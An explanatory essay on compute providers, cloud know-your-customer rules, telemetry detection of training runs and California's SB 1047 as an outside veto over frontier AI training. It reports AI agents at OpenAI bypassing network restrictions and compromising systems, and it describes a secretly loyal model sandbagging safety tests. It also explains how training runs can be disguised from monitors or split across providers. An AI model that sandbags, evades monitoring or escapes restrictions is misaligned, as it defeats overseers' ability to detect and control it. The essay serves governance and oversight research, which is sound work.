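# Compute providers and chip-level controls as an outside veto on frontier AI training

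## What it would mean for someone outside the lab to hold a veto

A frontier AI model is one of the most capable general-purpose models of its day. People in the field call the few companies that build these models labs, among them OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. To train a frontier model, a lab runs one very long computation on tens of thousands of specialised chips. Whoever controls those chips could in principle refuse to run the computation or stop it partway. An outside veto over frontier training is that power held by someone who does not answer to the lab's leaders, and a gate is any point at which that person can use it.

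Companies that rent out chips already hold something like a veto because they own the machines. Engineers have proposed building one into the chips themselves, and legislators have begun to write parts of it into law.

### What a frontier training run needs

A frontier model is a neural network, a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable values called weights. During training, chips pass data through the network, measure the error in its output and adjust the weights slightly to reduce it. They repeat these steps an enormous number of times. The whole computation is called a training run, whether it produces a new model or improves an existing one. Compute is the processing power used to train a model and later to run it for users.

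The unit for the size of a run is the FLOP, one floating-point operation, which is roughly a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Regulators already count in it. Heim, Anderljung and Belfield (2024), in *To Govern AI, We Must Govern Compute*, note that the European Union's AI Act puts extra requirements on models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, and that a US executive order of 2023 (since revoked) set its reporting line at 10²⁶. The total for a run is a simple product:

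total FLOP = number of chips × useful operations per chip per second × seconds

Suppose a lab has 50,000 chips and each completes 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. Together they complete 2 × 10¹⁹ a second, so a training run of 10²⁶ operations takes about 58 days. With half the chips, the same run takes about 116 days. Someone who wants to prevent the run can therefore take away chips or limit how long the lab can use them, but taking away only some of the chips may only delay it.

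An AI chip is a data-centre processor built for AI, such as an Nvidia GPU or a Google TPU. A cluster is a large number of AI chips joined by fast links. The chips in a frontier run exchange results constantly, and without fast links they would spend most of their time waiting. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) describes an Amazon cluster of 20,000 Nvidia chips that would draw more than 25 megawatts before counting networking, storage and cooling. The building for a cluster can cover several football fields and cost up to several billion dollars. These figures date from early 2024, when the compute behind notable models had been doubling about every six months, so they probably understate what a frontier run takes now.

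Few organisations can build a data centre large enough to train a frontier model, and many labs rent clusters from compute providers, the companies that own or operate them. In 2024, according to Sastry and colleagues, most AI development ran on rented chips, and Amazon, Microsoft and Google owned most of the data centres outside China that could train a large model. A lab that rents needs the provider's machines for the whole training run.

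### The worry about a lab's own leaders

Rosenbacke, Rosenbacke and colleagues write in *Who Can Say No?* (2026) that at most labs today an outsider "can ask, warn or publish, but cannot stop anything". They distinguish the ability to build, the ability to check and the authority to stop, and observe that different people hold each, with no structure to connect them. In September 2026, before the paper appeared, Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, called on the whole industry to slow the pace at which it makes its best models more capable, and promised outside evaluators permanent, employee-level access. Sam Altman committed OpenAI to the same step. Evaluators with that access may see a great deal, but access alone gives them no way to stop a training run.

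Rosenbacke and colleagues are mainly concerned with a race in which each company would like to go slower but can't slow the others. A veto also addresses the worry that a company's leaders might not want to be slowed, because they mean to use the model for themselves. *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), a Forethought report by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, gives the fullest account of this worry, covering how a very small group could use advanced AI to seize a state.

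In rough outline, the route through a lab begins when the lab's models become good enough to do AI research and the chief executive replaces human researchers with AI systems that follow his instructions. He tells those systems to give the next generation a secret loyalty, so that it serves him while appearing to serve customers and obey the law. That generation builds its successor and passes the loyalty on. In time, governments and armed forces buy the lab's systems or use them to design weapons, and the chief executive can then call on that loyalty. In April 2025, when the report came out, inserting a sophisticated loyalty would have taken a lot of technical work by people who might notice and object. Automating the research removes those people and the unplanned check they provided.

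Leaders could also keep the strongest model to themselves and use it for hacking, weapons design or political strategy. They could justify withholding it, since a lab has good reason not to release a model that can break into military networks. Forethought points out that senior figures influence how a lab divides its compute and could direct more of it to their own projects. A secretly loyal model could deliberately do badly in safety tests so that outsiders underestimate it.

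It is very hard to say how likely any of this is. The report assumes AI that surpasses the best human experts in the relevant fields. Its evidence for secret loyalties consists of laboratory demonstrations of models that hide a goal until a trigger appears, and it accepts that detection methods will improve too. In a podcast interview, AXRP's *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at 10% and called the number "very made up". He assumed two uncertain steps at around 40% each, then wondered whether the figure should be higher because a coup could come from a lab or from the government. We would not put weight on the number. The case for a veto rests more on his other remark, that few effective checks bind the chief executives of AI companies in practice, and on how much worse that becomes if their employees are no longer needed.

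Forethought recommends rules against helping with coups in the documents that govern how models behave, audits for secret loyalties, and security that holds even against a lab's most senior executives. It also recommends giving more people a say in what a lab develops. Labs should tell trusted outsiders who is using their AI systems, for what and with how much compute. Compute-heavy projects inside a lab could need sign-off from more people. Contracts between labs and governments could include a power to veto particularly dangerous projects, and regulation could require approval before certain developments. A footnote suggests discouraging AI companies from designing their own chips. None of the recommendations explicitly gives compute providers a duty to watch, refuse or report. Using them as a check on a lab's leaders extends Forethought's reasoning, but Forethought did not propose it.

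Davidson came closer in the interview, where he described monitoring large-scale compute use as a measure that could catch both misaligned AI and a coup in preparation. He added that people who fear a coup have to examine activity that the leadership has authorised, not just the rogue activity that people who fear misaligned AI look for. This matters for every gate, because a check that only verifies that the customer is genuine and the user has permission will always pass a run the chief executive has authorised.

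### Why the proposals settle on compute

A lab also needs data, algorithms and skilled people, and an outsider might try to withhold any of them. Sastry and colleagues (nineteen authors, five of whom worked at OpenAI) compared these inputs and the trained model on four properties.

| | Compute | Data | Algorithms | Talent | Trained model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detectable | High | Low | Low | Medium | Low |
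| Excludable | High | Medium | Low | Medium | Medium |
| Quantifiable | High | Medium | Medium | Low | Low |
| Concentrated supply | High | Low | Medium | Medium | High |

The ratings are the authors' judgement, based mostly on physical facts. Large clusters are detectable because they need land, permits, cooling and a lot of electricity. But someone could hide a data centre underground or inside another industrial site, and a satellite photograph of a known data centre does not show what its chips are computing.

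Chips are excludable because two users cannot use the same processing power at once, and whoever possesses a chip can disconnect it. An algorithm, by contrast, can spread easily once published, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption method in the 1970s. Chips are also countable and have known speeds, so an observer who knows what a cluster contains can estimate the largest training run it could complete in a month.

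A rule that applied to a few companies in the supply chain would cover most new frontier chips in the world. TSMC of Taiwan makes the large majority of the most advanced AI chips, and it depends on lithography machines that only the Dutch company ASML produces. At the time of the paper, Nvidia had over 90% of the data-centre GPU design market.

The last column of the table shows why the proposals concentrate on training. A finished model is a file that a thief or an insider can copy, and one copy runs on a small fraction of the chips that produced it. An outsider who waits until the model exists loses most of the physical advantage but keeps some, because running millions of copies at once would again take large clusters.

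This advantage may also shrink. Better algorithms reduce the compute needed for any given level of ability, and better methods of spreading a run across several sites would make it harder to notice. Some specialised models need little compute anyway. AlphaFold 2, which predicts the shapes of proteins, took fewer than 10²³ operations to train. Sastry and colleagues reply that the most capable general models will still come from whoever has the most compute, as long as adding compute keeps improving the models. This seems to us a fairly good reply to the worry about a lab's leaders, because they would be exploiting a lead over everyone else, but it is a poor reply to dangers that begin at a fixed level of ability, such as help with a biological weapon.

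The same four properties serve anyone who wants control for its own sake. *Commons-Governed Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI collectively, observes that owners tend by default to enclose a resource that is easy to meter and deny to others. Heim and colleagues, who favour governing compute, warn that doing so could entrench authoritarian regimes.

### Seeing a run, refusing it and stopping it

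Someone can easily have knowledge of a training run without power over it, or power without knowledge, though discussions of compute often treat the two as one. A compute provider can usually tell how many chips a customer is using, what type they are, when they are in use, and how much internet traffic they handle. Heim and colleagues explain that this information can help distinguish a training run, which typically reads its data from local storage, from a model serving users, which needs constant traffic. The provider can't tell from this information what the model is for.

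Even people with much better access can see a warning and fail to recognise it. Between May and July 2026, AI agents in OpenAI's internal training and evaluations got around network restrictions and compromised parts of the company's systems and another firm's. Rosenbacke and colleagues recount that engineers noticed some of the unauthorised traffic in May but understood its wider significance only after an audit in July.

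An outsider can block a training run only if the lab has to ask permission before starting it. A lab has to ask its supplier for a new cluster, but once it holds a long lease, it can start more runs without asking anyone unless a contract, a law or the hardware requires further consent. Sastry and colleagues suggest one possible mechanism for requiring that consent, a "start switch" that several parties would share.

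A veto holder who possesses the machines can always stop a run by disconnecting the network or the power, but must do so early enough to matter. Labs save copies of the weights at intervals during training, so an interrupted run leaves a partly trained model behind, and a lab that keeps a copy can resume on another cluster. Stopping a nine-week run in its second week prevents a great deal, but stopping it in the eighth may prevent very little, and the lab may already have a model worth using.

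A veto also depends on who can give the order. Rosenbacke and colleagues distinguish technical control, where someone can in fact halt the system, from institutional control, where identifiable people have the information, authority, independence and time to decide that it should halt. A data centre technician has technical control over every machine in the building. Whether anyone can tell that technician to cut off a lab, against the wishes of the lab and perhaps of the technician's own employer, depends on contracts, law and courage.

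### Five questions for any proposed veto

Anyone who proposes an outside veto over training has five questions to answer.

1. Is the holder independent of the lab, and of any single ruler? A provider that earns its living from a lab has a reason to keep the chips running, and Sastry and colleagues would rather not leave such decisions to cloud companies for that reason. Heads of state are no obvious refuge, since Forethought lists them beside lab executives among the people most likely to stage an AI-enabled coup.

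2. Does the holder learn of the run in time? The holder needs to know that a run is planned or under way, and enough about its purpose to have grounds for objecting, before the lab has a usable model.

3. Can the holder stop the run? This takes both the physical means and the right to use them. Rosenbacke and colleagues add a useful test, which is whether anyone has ever used the stop or tried it out under independent observation.

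4. Which compute escapes the holder? A lab may own clusters, rent from a rival provider, or have access to chips abroad or to older chips without the new controls. What matters is whether the remainder could finish the run, even slowly.

5. Who restrains the holder? A veto takes power from a lab's leaders and gives it to someone else, who could use it to extract money, favour a competitor or punish a political opponent. Heim and colleagues suggest judicial review, internal inspectors and public reports as safeguards on a regulator. A private company that pulls the plug under its own terms of service may face none of these.

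## The proposal that cloud operators watch and stop training runs

Compute providers can already cut off a lab's access, and the most developed proposal for an outside veto would require them to do so in certain circumstances. It grew out of a narrower proposal by Egan and Heim (2023), *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, which asked the US government to make providers check the identity of their largest customers. The model was banking, where know-your-customer rules require a bank to establish who a client is and who ultimately owns the client's company, watch the account and report suspicious activity. Egan and Heim were responding to a gap in export controls, which stopped Chinese companies from buying advanced American chips but not from renting time on them. No law obliged providers to find out who was renting. Egan and Heim also saw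 an advantage in renting, because a provider can shut off access to a rented chip at any time, while a chip that has left the country can't be recalled.

*Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) widened the identity check into four roles for the provider. As a securer, the provider protects the lab's model and methods from theft. Large providers already have guards, firewalls and patched firmware, though these defences would almost certainly fail against state-backed hackers. As a record keeper, the provider stores data on who used how much compute, so that investigators can trace an accident back to a developer. It already keeps most of these records for billing. As a verifier, it checks customers' identities and whether they are running what they said they would run, which requires new tools for interpreting the records. As an enforcer, it refuses, slows or ends access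 for customers who break a rule.

As an enforcer, a provider could veto a training run. It could refuse to hand over a cluster until the lab proves that it has notified the government or holds a licence, or pause a run that has used more compute than the lab's approval allows. Heim and colleagues rate cutting off a customer's account as highly feasible, because providers already do it. They rate stopping one particular model as impossible at present without looking at the customer's code or data. A provider may therefore have to choose between cutting off everything the customer rents and doing nothing. That choice is hard to make on a suspicion if the same account also serves the lab's paying users.

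The legal means were less developed than the technical ones. In 2024, no US authority explicitly required providers to stop customers from training frontier models that might later do harm. Heim and colleagues wrote that the government would need new powers. Legislators in California and Washington have since taken up parts of the proposal.

The identity checks on their own would do little to restrain a lab's leaders. Egan and Heim's signs of a high-risk customer include a place on a sanctions list, directors with ties to a country of concern, unexplained funding, and a request for much more compute than today's leading models take. An established American lab would show none of these except perhaps the last, which any lab would show when about to train a bigger model. Egan and Heim would also let the government order a provider to pause or end service, but only to a customer found in violation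 of the scheme. The system they would build around the checks would be more useful for a veto, because providers would track each large customer's total compute, ask what it is for, and have a channel for receiving orders to stop.

### What an operator can see without reading code

Cloud customers pay partly for privacy. Providers promise not to look at a customer's code or data unless they must do so to keep the cluster working or to comply with the law. They can still learn a good deal without looking at either. Heim and colleagues interviewed six commercial providers between October 2023 and February 2024 and found that they often already collected detailed measurements to improve their services.

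| What the provider can read | Who collects it now | What it shows | Could a customer disguise it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number and type of chips, hours of use | Providers generally, for billing | The largest run the customer could have completed | Very difficult or impossible |
| Traffic between machines | Some providers | Which machines are working on the same job | Yes, possibly at a high cost in efficiency |
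| Power draw | Some providers | How hard the chips are working, and perhaps whether they are training | Yes, at a high cost in efficiency |
| Activity inside each machine, such as how busy the chips and their memory are | Some providers | A closer estimate of the operations performed | Yes, probably with some loss of speed |
| Code, data and model settings | Providers do not normally collect it | What the model is and what it is learning | Does not arise |

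The layout of the network helps a provider identify training runs, because two machines that cannot exchange data quickly are unlikely to be working on the same run. An order for tens of thousands of AI chips on one fast network already gives the provider good reason to suspect that the customer is planning a large training run.

Some large customers rent "bare metal" machines, where the provider supplies the hardware and the customer runs all the software. The provider then probably loses its readings from inside the machines. It still controls the network, so it keeps the coarser signals and can disconnect the customer.

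### Recognising a training run from its readings

Heim and colleagues expected a frontier training run to stand out because it would use tens of thousands of chips at a fairly constant rate, with regular patterns of traffic between them and little traffic to the internet. They cited 95% accuracy on data from the MIT Supercloud, a research computing cluster, as evidence that software can classify jobs from such readings.

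That result covers only 26 varieties of common neural network, in jobs that researchers ran themselves and labelled by hand. *The MIT Supercloud Workload Classification Challenge* (Tang, Chen and colleagues, 2022) describes how they ran 3,430 jobs on a system with 448 Nvidia V100 chips and recorded seven readings from each chip, including its utilisation, memory use, temperature and power draw. In *An Evaluation of Low Overhead Time Series Preprocessing Techniques*, Weiss, McDonald and colleagues (2022) then cut each recording into windows and gave the average and spread of the readings in each window to standard classification software. The best versions named the right network more than 95% of the time.

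Every job in the data was a deep learning job, so the experiment could not show whether software can tell training from a climate simulation or from a finished model answering users. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives the 95% as accuracy in identifying AI training, which Weiss and colleagues did not test. Weiss and colleagues also appear to have split the recordings between training and test sets at random, without keeping each job's recordings together. A job on several chips produced several similar recordings, so some jobs probably had recordings in both sets, which would inflate the measured accuracy.

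Heim and colleagues also caution that jobs researchers run for a dataset are more uniform than real customers' jobs, and that the experiments covered few kinds and sizes of hardware. Even a 5% error rate may be too high if an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator. If a provider checks 1,000 large jobs, of which ten are frontier training runs, and the software misclassifies 5% of each kind, it will flag nine or ten of the real runs and about 50 other jobs.

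Above all, nobody at MIT was trying to hide what they were running. In April 2026 Ansari rated workload classification as ready for use where customers cooperate, but noted that its accuracy against deliberate evasion was still untested. Two months later, Rahman and Tajdari tested this in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (2026). They recorded 1,404 runs on nine models of Nvidia chip, using only readings that the chips supply without slowing down. Their software distinguished training from other work with 98.2% accuracy. Over five rounds, they then devised ways to disguise training and improved the software to detect them. Accuracy fell to between 43% and 87% on the hardest disguises when the software had no earlier examples of them. The tests used at most eight data-centre chips at a time, so they provide little direct evidence about a cluster of 50,000.

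Other researchers have tried to detect training without the operator's own readings, which matters if the operator is the party under suspicion. Gargiulo (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, measured the power draw of a single Nvidia H200 with an external probe and distinguished training, inference (running a finished model) and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, examined whether a single meter could detect training from a whole site's power use. Chips in a training run alternate between calculating and exchanging results about once a second, and the site's power rises and falls with them. On simulated data, their method detected at least 96% of undisguised runs, with a 1% false alarm rate.

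The best disguise they found hid training in up to 73% of five-minute observations, but over a full day the meter detected at least 87% of the disguised runs. In small-scale training, the disguise also required 1.9 to 3.7 times the compute to reach the same result. If the increase were similar at the frontier, a lab hiding a run would also have to hide a much larger purchase of chips. But the meter responds to a rhythm, and other work with a similar rhythm also sets it off.

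A provider can usually tell what its largest customers are doing, since a lab that rents 50,000 linked chips for two months is probably training a model or serving a great many users. The purpose of a training run is harder to establish. A run that adds a hidden loyalty to a model could produce the same readings as one that makes it better at chemistry. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers ask customers to declare what they intend to do, compare the declarations with the readings, and investigate any mismatch. A lab's leaders could still truthfully declare a training run without mentioning the hidden loyalty. If an employee later came forward, a regulator could at least hold the leaders to their declaration.

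### Counting the operations

A provider can establish the size of a customer's workload more easily than its purpose. Heim and colleagues call the estimate of a customer's total operations compute accounting, and the simplest version needs only the customer's bill. As before, the provider multiplies the number of chips by their useful speed and the running time. Useful speed is the chip's peak speed times its utilisation, the share of the peak that goes into useful work. Utilisation falls well short of 100% because chips spend time waiting for data and for each other. Nvidia's H100 has a peak speed of about 989 teraFLOP per second (989 × 10¹² operations) in the 16-bit arithmetic common in training. At an assumed 40% utilisation, each chip completes about 3.96 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second. A run of 10²⁶ operations then takes 2.53 × 10¹¹ chip-seconds, or about 70 million chip-hours. On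 50,000 chips that is again about 58 days.

The provider knows exactly how many chip-hours a customer has used, but knows the utilisation only roughly. At 30% utilisation, the same 70 million chip-hours yield about 7.5 × 10²⁵ operations, and at 50% they yield about 1.25 × 10²⁶. The chip-hours still set an upper limit on the number of operations. Even at full peak speed, 10²⁶ operations would take 28 million H100-hours, so a customer who has used fewer cannot have crossed the threshold on that provider's chips. The provider can narrow the estimate if it can also read the counters inside the chips or the traffic to their memory.

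The bill can also make a training run look larger than it was. Labs experiment and repeat work before they settle on a final run, and Egan and Heim put the total compute at perhaps two to four times that of the final run. A lab that has used 70 million chip-hours may have used only 18 to 35 million of them to train the model it keeps.

For customers whose needs are unclear at the start, Egan and Heim propose warnings at levels such as 50% and 80% of the threshold. In the example above, the warnings would come on about day 29 and day 47. The second would be late for anyone who wants to prevent the model from being built, since it would already be largely trained. But Egan and Heim don't expect to rely on the warnings, because orders this large cost tens of millions of dollars, chips are scarce, and the customer has to negotiate with a sales team in advance. The provider can therefore best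 refuse before it signs the lease. After that, it learns of further runs only from the readings.

### What a threshold misses

A lab could divide its training among several providers so that none of them sees the whole, much as some bank customers in the United States split up large sums because banks must report cash transactions above $10,000. Heim and colleagues think this would be hard at the frontier. Each new generation of models has typically needed about ten times the compute of the last. If the threshold sits just above the current generation, a lab training the next one would need more than ten providers to stay below the threshold at each, and few companies have large enough clusters. Their argument is weaker for a lab that wants only a modest improvement on its current model.

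Providers would have to share information to detect a training run split among them. Competitors who share customer data may break antitrust law, so Egan and Heim want official guidance on what the law allows. They also point to cryptographic methods that let two companies find the customers they have in common without revealing the rest. Providers should watch how fast a customer computes as well as the total, because a lab might use one provider after another. Rahman and Tajdari warn that this defence fails if each provider can't recognise training on its own machines. Heim and colleagues would apply the same duties to labs that train on their own clusters and so have no outside provider, with direct inspection by a regulator if necessary.

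Reinforcement learning is harder for a provider to recognise. In this later stage of training, a model attempts tasks, and training adjusts its weights to favour the attempts that succeed. Much of the compute goes into generating the attempts, which can look to a provider like a model answering users. Heim and colleagues judged that providers could probably detect the long first stage of training and the large-scale use of a finished model, but they made no such claim about the stage in between. A leader who wanted to give an existing model a hidden loyalty might need only that stage, and the compute it uses could fall far below a threshold set for whole models.

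A training threshold doesn't cover inference. Egan and Heim left inference out of their scheme, but Heim and colleagues include it, arguing that the compute a customer uses for inference indicates roughly how many copies of a model are running and how fast. Covering inference matters when leaders keep their strongest model to themselves and use it for hacking or political strategy, because by then training is over and they need chips only to run the model.

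A fixed threshold also becomes less useful over time, in two ways. Ansari points out that the compute behind frontier models keeps doubling, so the European Union's fixed threshold covers more and more models that are no longer exceptional. Better algorithms have the opposite effect, because they let equally capable models fall below a threshold. If they halve the compute needed for a given level of ability every year, a model that once took 70 million chip-hours would take fewer than nine million after three years, and a provider watching for 70 million would miss it.

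Egan and Heim propose that government and industry regularly review the threshold, lowering it as algorithms improve or raising it if society gets better at coping with the risks. This is sensible if the regulator can see how fast algorithms are improving, but when a lab keeps its best methods secret, neither the provider nor the regulator knows how much ability the lab gets from each chip-hour. Heim and colleagues suggest adding other triggers, such as the type of training data, the design of the model, or how far it can act without supervision, but most of these depend on information the provider cannot see.

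### The provider's interest in keeping the customer

A provider earns money by selling access to compute, and a frontier lab may be its largest customer. Some providers have also invested in the labs they serve. Heim and colleagues cite the ties between Microsoft and OpenAI and between Amazon and Anthropic, and write that such pairs have "unusually strong incentives to collude on false reporting" because both companies gain from rapid progress. A provider that stops a run loses revenue immediately, and other labs may hesitate to sign with it.

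One reply is that a regulator should issue or refuse approval and the provider should only carry out the decision. Heim and colleagues describe much of what this would require: formal rules on when a developer may have compute at a given scale, official channels between providers and regulators, and a clear division of authority between them. Airlines do roughly this when they check passengers' identities and deny boarding under government rules.

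This is a good answer to the fear that a provider will weigh its revenue against public safety. However, the regulator would still get most of its information from the provider, which could fail to notice a suspicious run without ever refusing an order. Egan and Heim describe a similar problem in banking. US regulators did not enforce the Bank Secrecy Act's reporting rules between 1972 and 1985, and few banks complied. Reports rose sharply only after the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty in 1985. For compute, the two papers propose fines, spot checks, rewards for whistleblowers, licences for providers and limits on the closest partnerships with labs. Regulators would need enough technical staff to use these powers, and Egan and Heim expect the companies to know much more than the government at first.

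The other difficulty is that the veto becomes only as independent as the government that holds it. Heim and colleagues say that a regulatory scheme should include an appeal process, which would protect a lab against an arbitrary refusal. It would not help if the lab's leaders and the head of state were working together. A provider acting on its own judgement might then be the only party left to refuse, but the division of labour would have left the decision to the government. Heim and colleagues do leave providers some room to act on their own judgement. They suggest that providers write safety conditions into their terms of service and enforce them without waiting for a regulator, though the profit motive would then bear on the provider's decision again.

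### The objection from privacy

Customers and civil libertarians have reason to dislike a scheme in which infrastructure companies watch their customers for the state. Heim and colleagues acknowledge that in 2022 the US government used its foreign intelligence powers to order Microsoft to give it access to at least 42,000 accounts, and that European courts have twice struck down agreements on sending personal data to the United States. Foreign customers might move to providers in countries with fewer rules, which would weaken the scheme.

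Heim and colleagues reply that the scheme would affect very few customers. Only large companies train frontier models, and privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation chiefly protect individuals. The provider would use billing records and machine readings, not customers' code or data, and in most cases would report to the government only when it had reasonable grounds to suspect a violation. This largely answers the worry about ordinary users, as long as the threshold stays high and legislators don't extend the duties to everyone who rents a server.

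It is a weaker answer for the labs, because machine readings can reveal what a job is running. Weiss and colleagues could tell from seven such readings which neural network a job was using. The design of a frontier model is a trade secret, and Google, which rents clusters to other labs, trains competing models. Heim and colleagues accept that some readings could expose details of a customer's work, and want providers to state in their terms of service what they will collect and how they will use it.

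They see more promise in hardware that lets a customer prove one fact without revealing others. Some recent processors, including the H100, contain a trusted execution environment, a protected area whose contents the machine's owner cannot read. It can issue a signed statement about what ran inside. A lab could use this to show a regulator that it ran a particular safety test, or that it did not train on a particular dataset, while hiding everything else from the provider. In 2024 nobody had fully validated these methods in commercial use, and work on proving facts about training was less advanced than work on auditing finished models.

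## California's shutdown duty for cluster operators and the federal rules beside it

In August 2024 the California legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by State Senator Scott Wiener that would have required compute providers to be able to cut off a lab. The bill mainly covered companies that develop frontier models, but one section took up research proposals for identity checks and enforcement by cloud companies. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill that September. Most later American rules on cloud computing deal with foreign customers, so SB 1047 remains the clearest attempt to apply such duties to domestic labs.

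### What an operator had to do

The final text of the California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024) would have applied to anyone who operated a "computing cluster", which it defined as a set of machines that can train AI, with links faster than 100 gigabits per second and a theoretical peak of at least 10²⁰ operations per second. A "covered model" was one that took more than 10²⁶ operations and more than $100 million of compute to train. Retraining such a model with at least 3 × 10²⁵ operations, at a cost above $10 million, would also have produced a covered model.

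Operators needed written procedures for any customer using enough compute to train a covered model. Under those procedures they had to:

- record who the customer was, how it paid, how to reach it and what it wanted the cluster for;
- assess whether it intended to train a covered model, and check again before each further use on that scale;
- log the internet addresses and times at which it connected;
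- keep records of all this for seven years and hand them to the state's Attorney General on request;
- be able to shut down promptly any resources the customer was using to train or operate models.

Once a lab rented enough compute to train a covered model, the operator had to be able to shut down everything the lab was training or running there, including small training runs and finished models. But an operator that concluded a lab meant to train a covered model had no duty to act on that conclusion. It could record the conclusion and still rent the lab the compute, and it had to tell the Attorney General only if asked.

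The bill's definition of a cluster could exclude some that were able to train a covered model. At the H100's peak speed in 16-bit arithmetic, a cluster needed roughly 101,000 chips to qualify, so the 50,000-chip cluster in the earlier example would fall outside the definition even though it could train a covered model in about 58 days. The chip is about twice as fast in 8-bit arithmetic, which would put the same cluster almost exactly at the threshold, and the bill did not specify which arithmetic to count. The phrase "sufficient to train a covered model" was overly broad because it set no time limit, so even a thousand H100s would be sufficient given eight years.

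The operator's duties would have applied only where it had a customer. A lab training on its own cluster, as Google does, would have had to build a shutdown capability as a developer, but its own managers would have decided when to use it. The bill also defined an operator as a nongovernmental person, so it would not have covered a government's own clusters.

### Who could have ordered a shutdown

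The section on operators did not specify who could order a shutdown or on what grounds. The March version was a little more specific: according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024), it would have required operators to be able to shut customers down "in the event of an emergency". That version would also have set up a committee to advise the governor on when to proclaim a state of emergency over AI, though the analysis does not connect this committee to the shutdown duty. By August, the operators' section no longer mentioned an emergency.

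The final bill would still have let the Attorney General sue over any violation and ask for an injunction. A judge could presumably have ordered a lab to stop training, or perhaps ordered its provider to stop serving it. The March and June versions had expressly allowed a court to order a full shutdown, but only in response to harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The final text no longer mentioned shutdown orders, and it kept the condition of harm or imminent threat for fines on developers but not for injunctions.

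A lab's leaders would have violated the Act by, for example, starting to train a covered model without a written safety protocol. They would also have had to take reasonable care to avoid unreasonable risks of "critical harm", which meant mass casualties, certain kinds of damage worth at least $500 million, or something comparably grave. A plan to give a model a hidden loyalty might have created such a risk. The Attorney General could have acted only after learning of the plan, most likely from one of the lab's employees, whom the Act would have protected from retaliation for reporting it.

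An operator that failed in its own duties faced a fine of at most $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one, with total fines for related violations capped at $10 million. By definition, training a covered model took more than $100 million of compute at cloud prices, so the first fine would have done little to deter a provider afraid of losing the developer as a customer.

### The rule on prices and access

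The earlier versions also required operators to publish a uniform price schedule and barred them from "unlawful discrimination or noncompetitive activity" when setting prices or granting access. Operators could still offer discounts to public bodies, universities and noncommercial researchers. Wiener wanted small companies to have the same chances as large ones. Economic Security California Action, one of the bill's sponsors, pointed out that Amazon, Google and Microsoft controlled much of the cloud and had interests in the companies that rented from them.

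This rule was still in the bill in June, according to the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis, *SB 1047 (Wiener)* (2024). The version that reached the governor did not contain it. The rule came from competition policy, but it would also have limited a provider's veto, since a cloud company could have found it harder to cut off a rival lab and call the decision a safety measure. It covered only "unlawful" discrimination, so it might have added little to existing law. The final bill required operators to build an off switch but added no limit on their reasons for using it. It also did not protect an operator that cut off a customer by mistake from a suit for breach of contract.

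### The arguments and the veto

Wiener argued that the operator duties would "help prevent the dangerous misuse of AI systems by malicious actors and geopolitical adversaries". Like the identity checks that Egan and Heim proposed, these duties would not have blocked any well-known lab.

Industry groups fought the bill, but the objections the Senate committee quotes concern other parts of it. A coalition led by the California Chamber of Commerce argued that the compute threshold would be obsolete within a year and that developers could not certify a model as safe before training it. Another trade group, Chamber of Progress, called the dangers imaginary. Critics objected more clearly to the monitoring itself in the debate over a similar federal rule.

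The Assembly committee replied that the bill created no licensing regime and banned no model for its size. That was a fair answer to companies that feared a state veto, but it also shows how little the operator duties would have done to create one. The committee also noticed that a lab could alter a model in important ways with far less compute than the bill's threshold for retraining. OpenAI had reported that its models' behaviour begins to change after 50 to 100 training examples, or roughly 200,000 tokens (fragments of words), while leaked figures put the original training of GPT-4 at 13 trillion tokens.

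In his *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) mentioned compute providers only when summarising the bill and did not object to their duties. He objected to regulating models by size. He wrote that a law aimed at the largest models could give the public "a false sense of security" because smaller specialised models might prove as dangerous, and that the bill ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He accepted that California might have to act alone.

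If Newsom was right that size is a poor guide to danger, any check at the cluster is less useful, because providers can measure size better than anything else. His argument is weaker when the concern is a lab's own leaders, because they would be relying on a lead over everyone else.

### The federal route

President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of October 2023, had already required companies to report plans for training runs above 10²⁶ operations, and told cloud providers to find out whether foreign customers were training AI models on American machines (Bernabei, Baker and Fabrizio, 2024, *Legal Challenges to Compute Governance*). SB 1047 took its definition of a cluster almost word for word from the order, which also required owners of such clusters to report their location and size. The order gave nobody the power to refuse a domestic lab's training run.

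In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed a rule to carry out the part about foreign customers. *Can BIS Control the Cloud?* (Welch, 2024) includes an analysis by Tim Fist, one of the researchers behind the proposal for provider oversight. The rule would require American cloud companies to verify their customers' identities, make foreign resellers do the same, and report within 15 days when they knew that a foreign person was training a large model with dangerous potential. The report would include the compute involved and the expected start and end dates.

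The proposed rule would also have let Commerce order providers to restrict a foreign customer with a pattern of malicious cyber activity, or a whole country where such activity was common. Providers would have had up to 180 days to comply. A 58-day training run could finish three times in that period, so the power would have been better suited to excluding a customer from future runs than to stopping a current one.

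Fist thought the rule was a solid start but expected customers to evade it, since anyone with enough money for a frontier training run could also pay for shell companies and false papers. He also asked whether a French lab would want its American cloud provider, often a direct competitor, to record what kind of model it was training. Commerce had not finalised the rule when President Trump revoked Executive Order 14110 in January 2025. The revocation removed the main basis for the reports on training runs, though the identity checks also drew on an order from Trump's first term.

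Commerce then returned to export controls. In guidance issued in May 2025, it warned companies that they might need a licence to supply advanced chips, or services using them, if they knew the chips would train models for Chinese parties to use for military intelligence or weapons of mass destruction. Ordinary commercial training remained largely unrestricted, and the rental gap that Egan and Heim had described remained largely open. According to Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026), data centres in Southeast Asia and the Middle East could generally buy American chips and rent them to Chinese companies.

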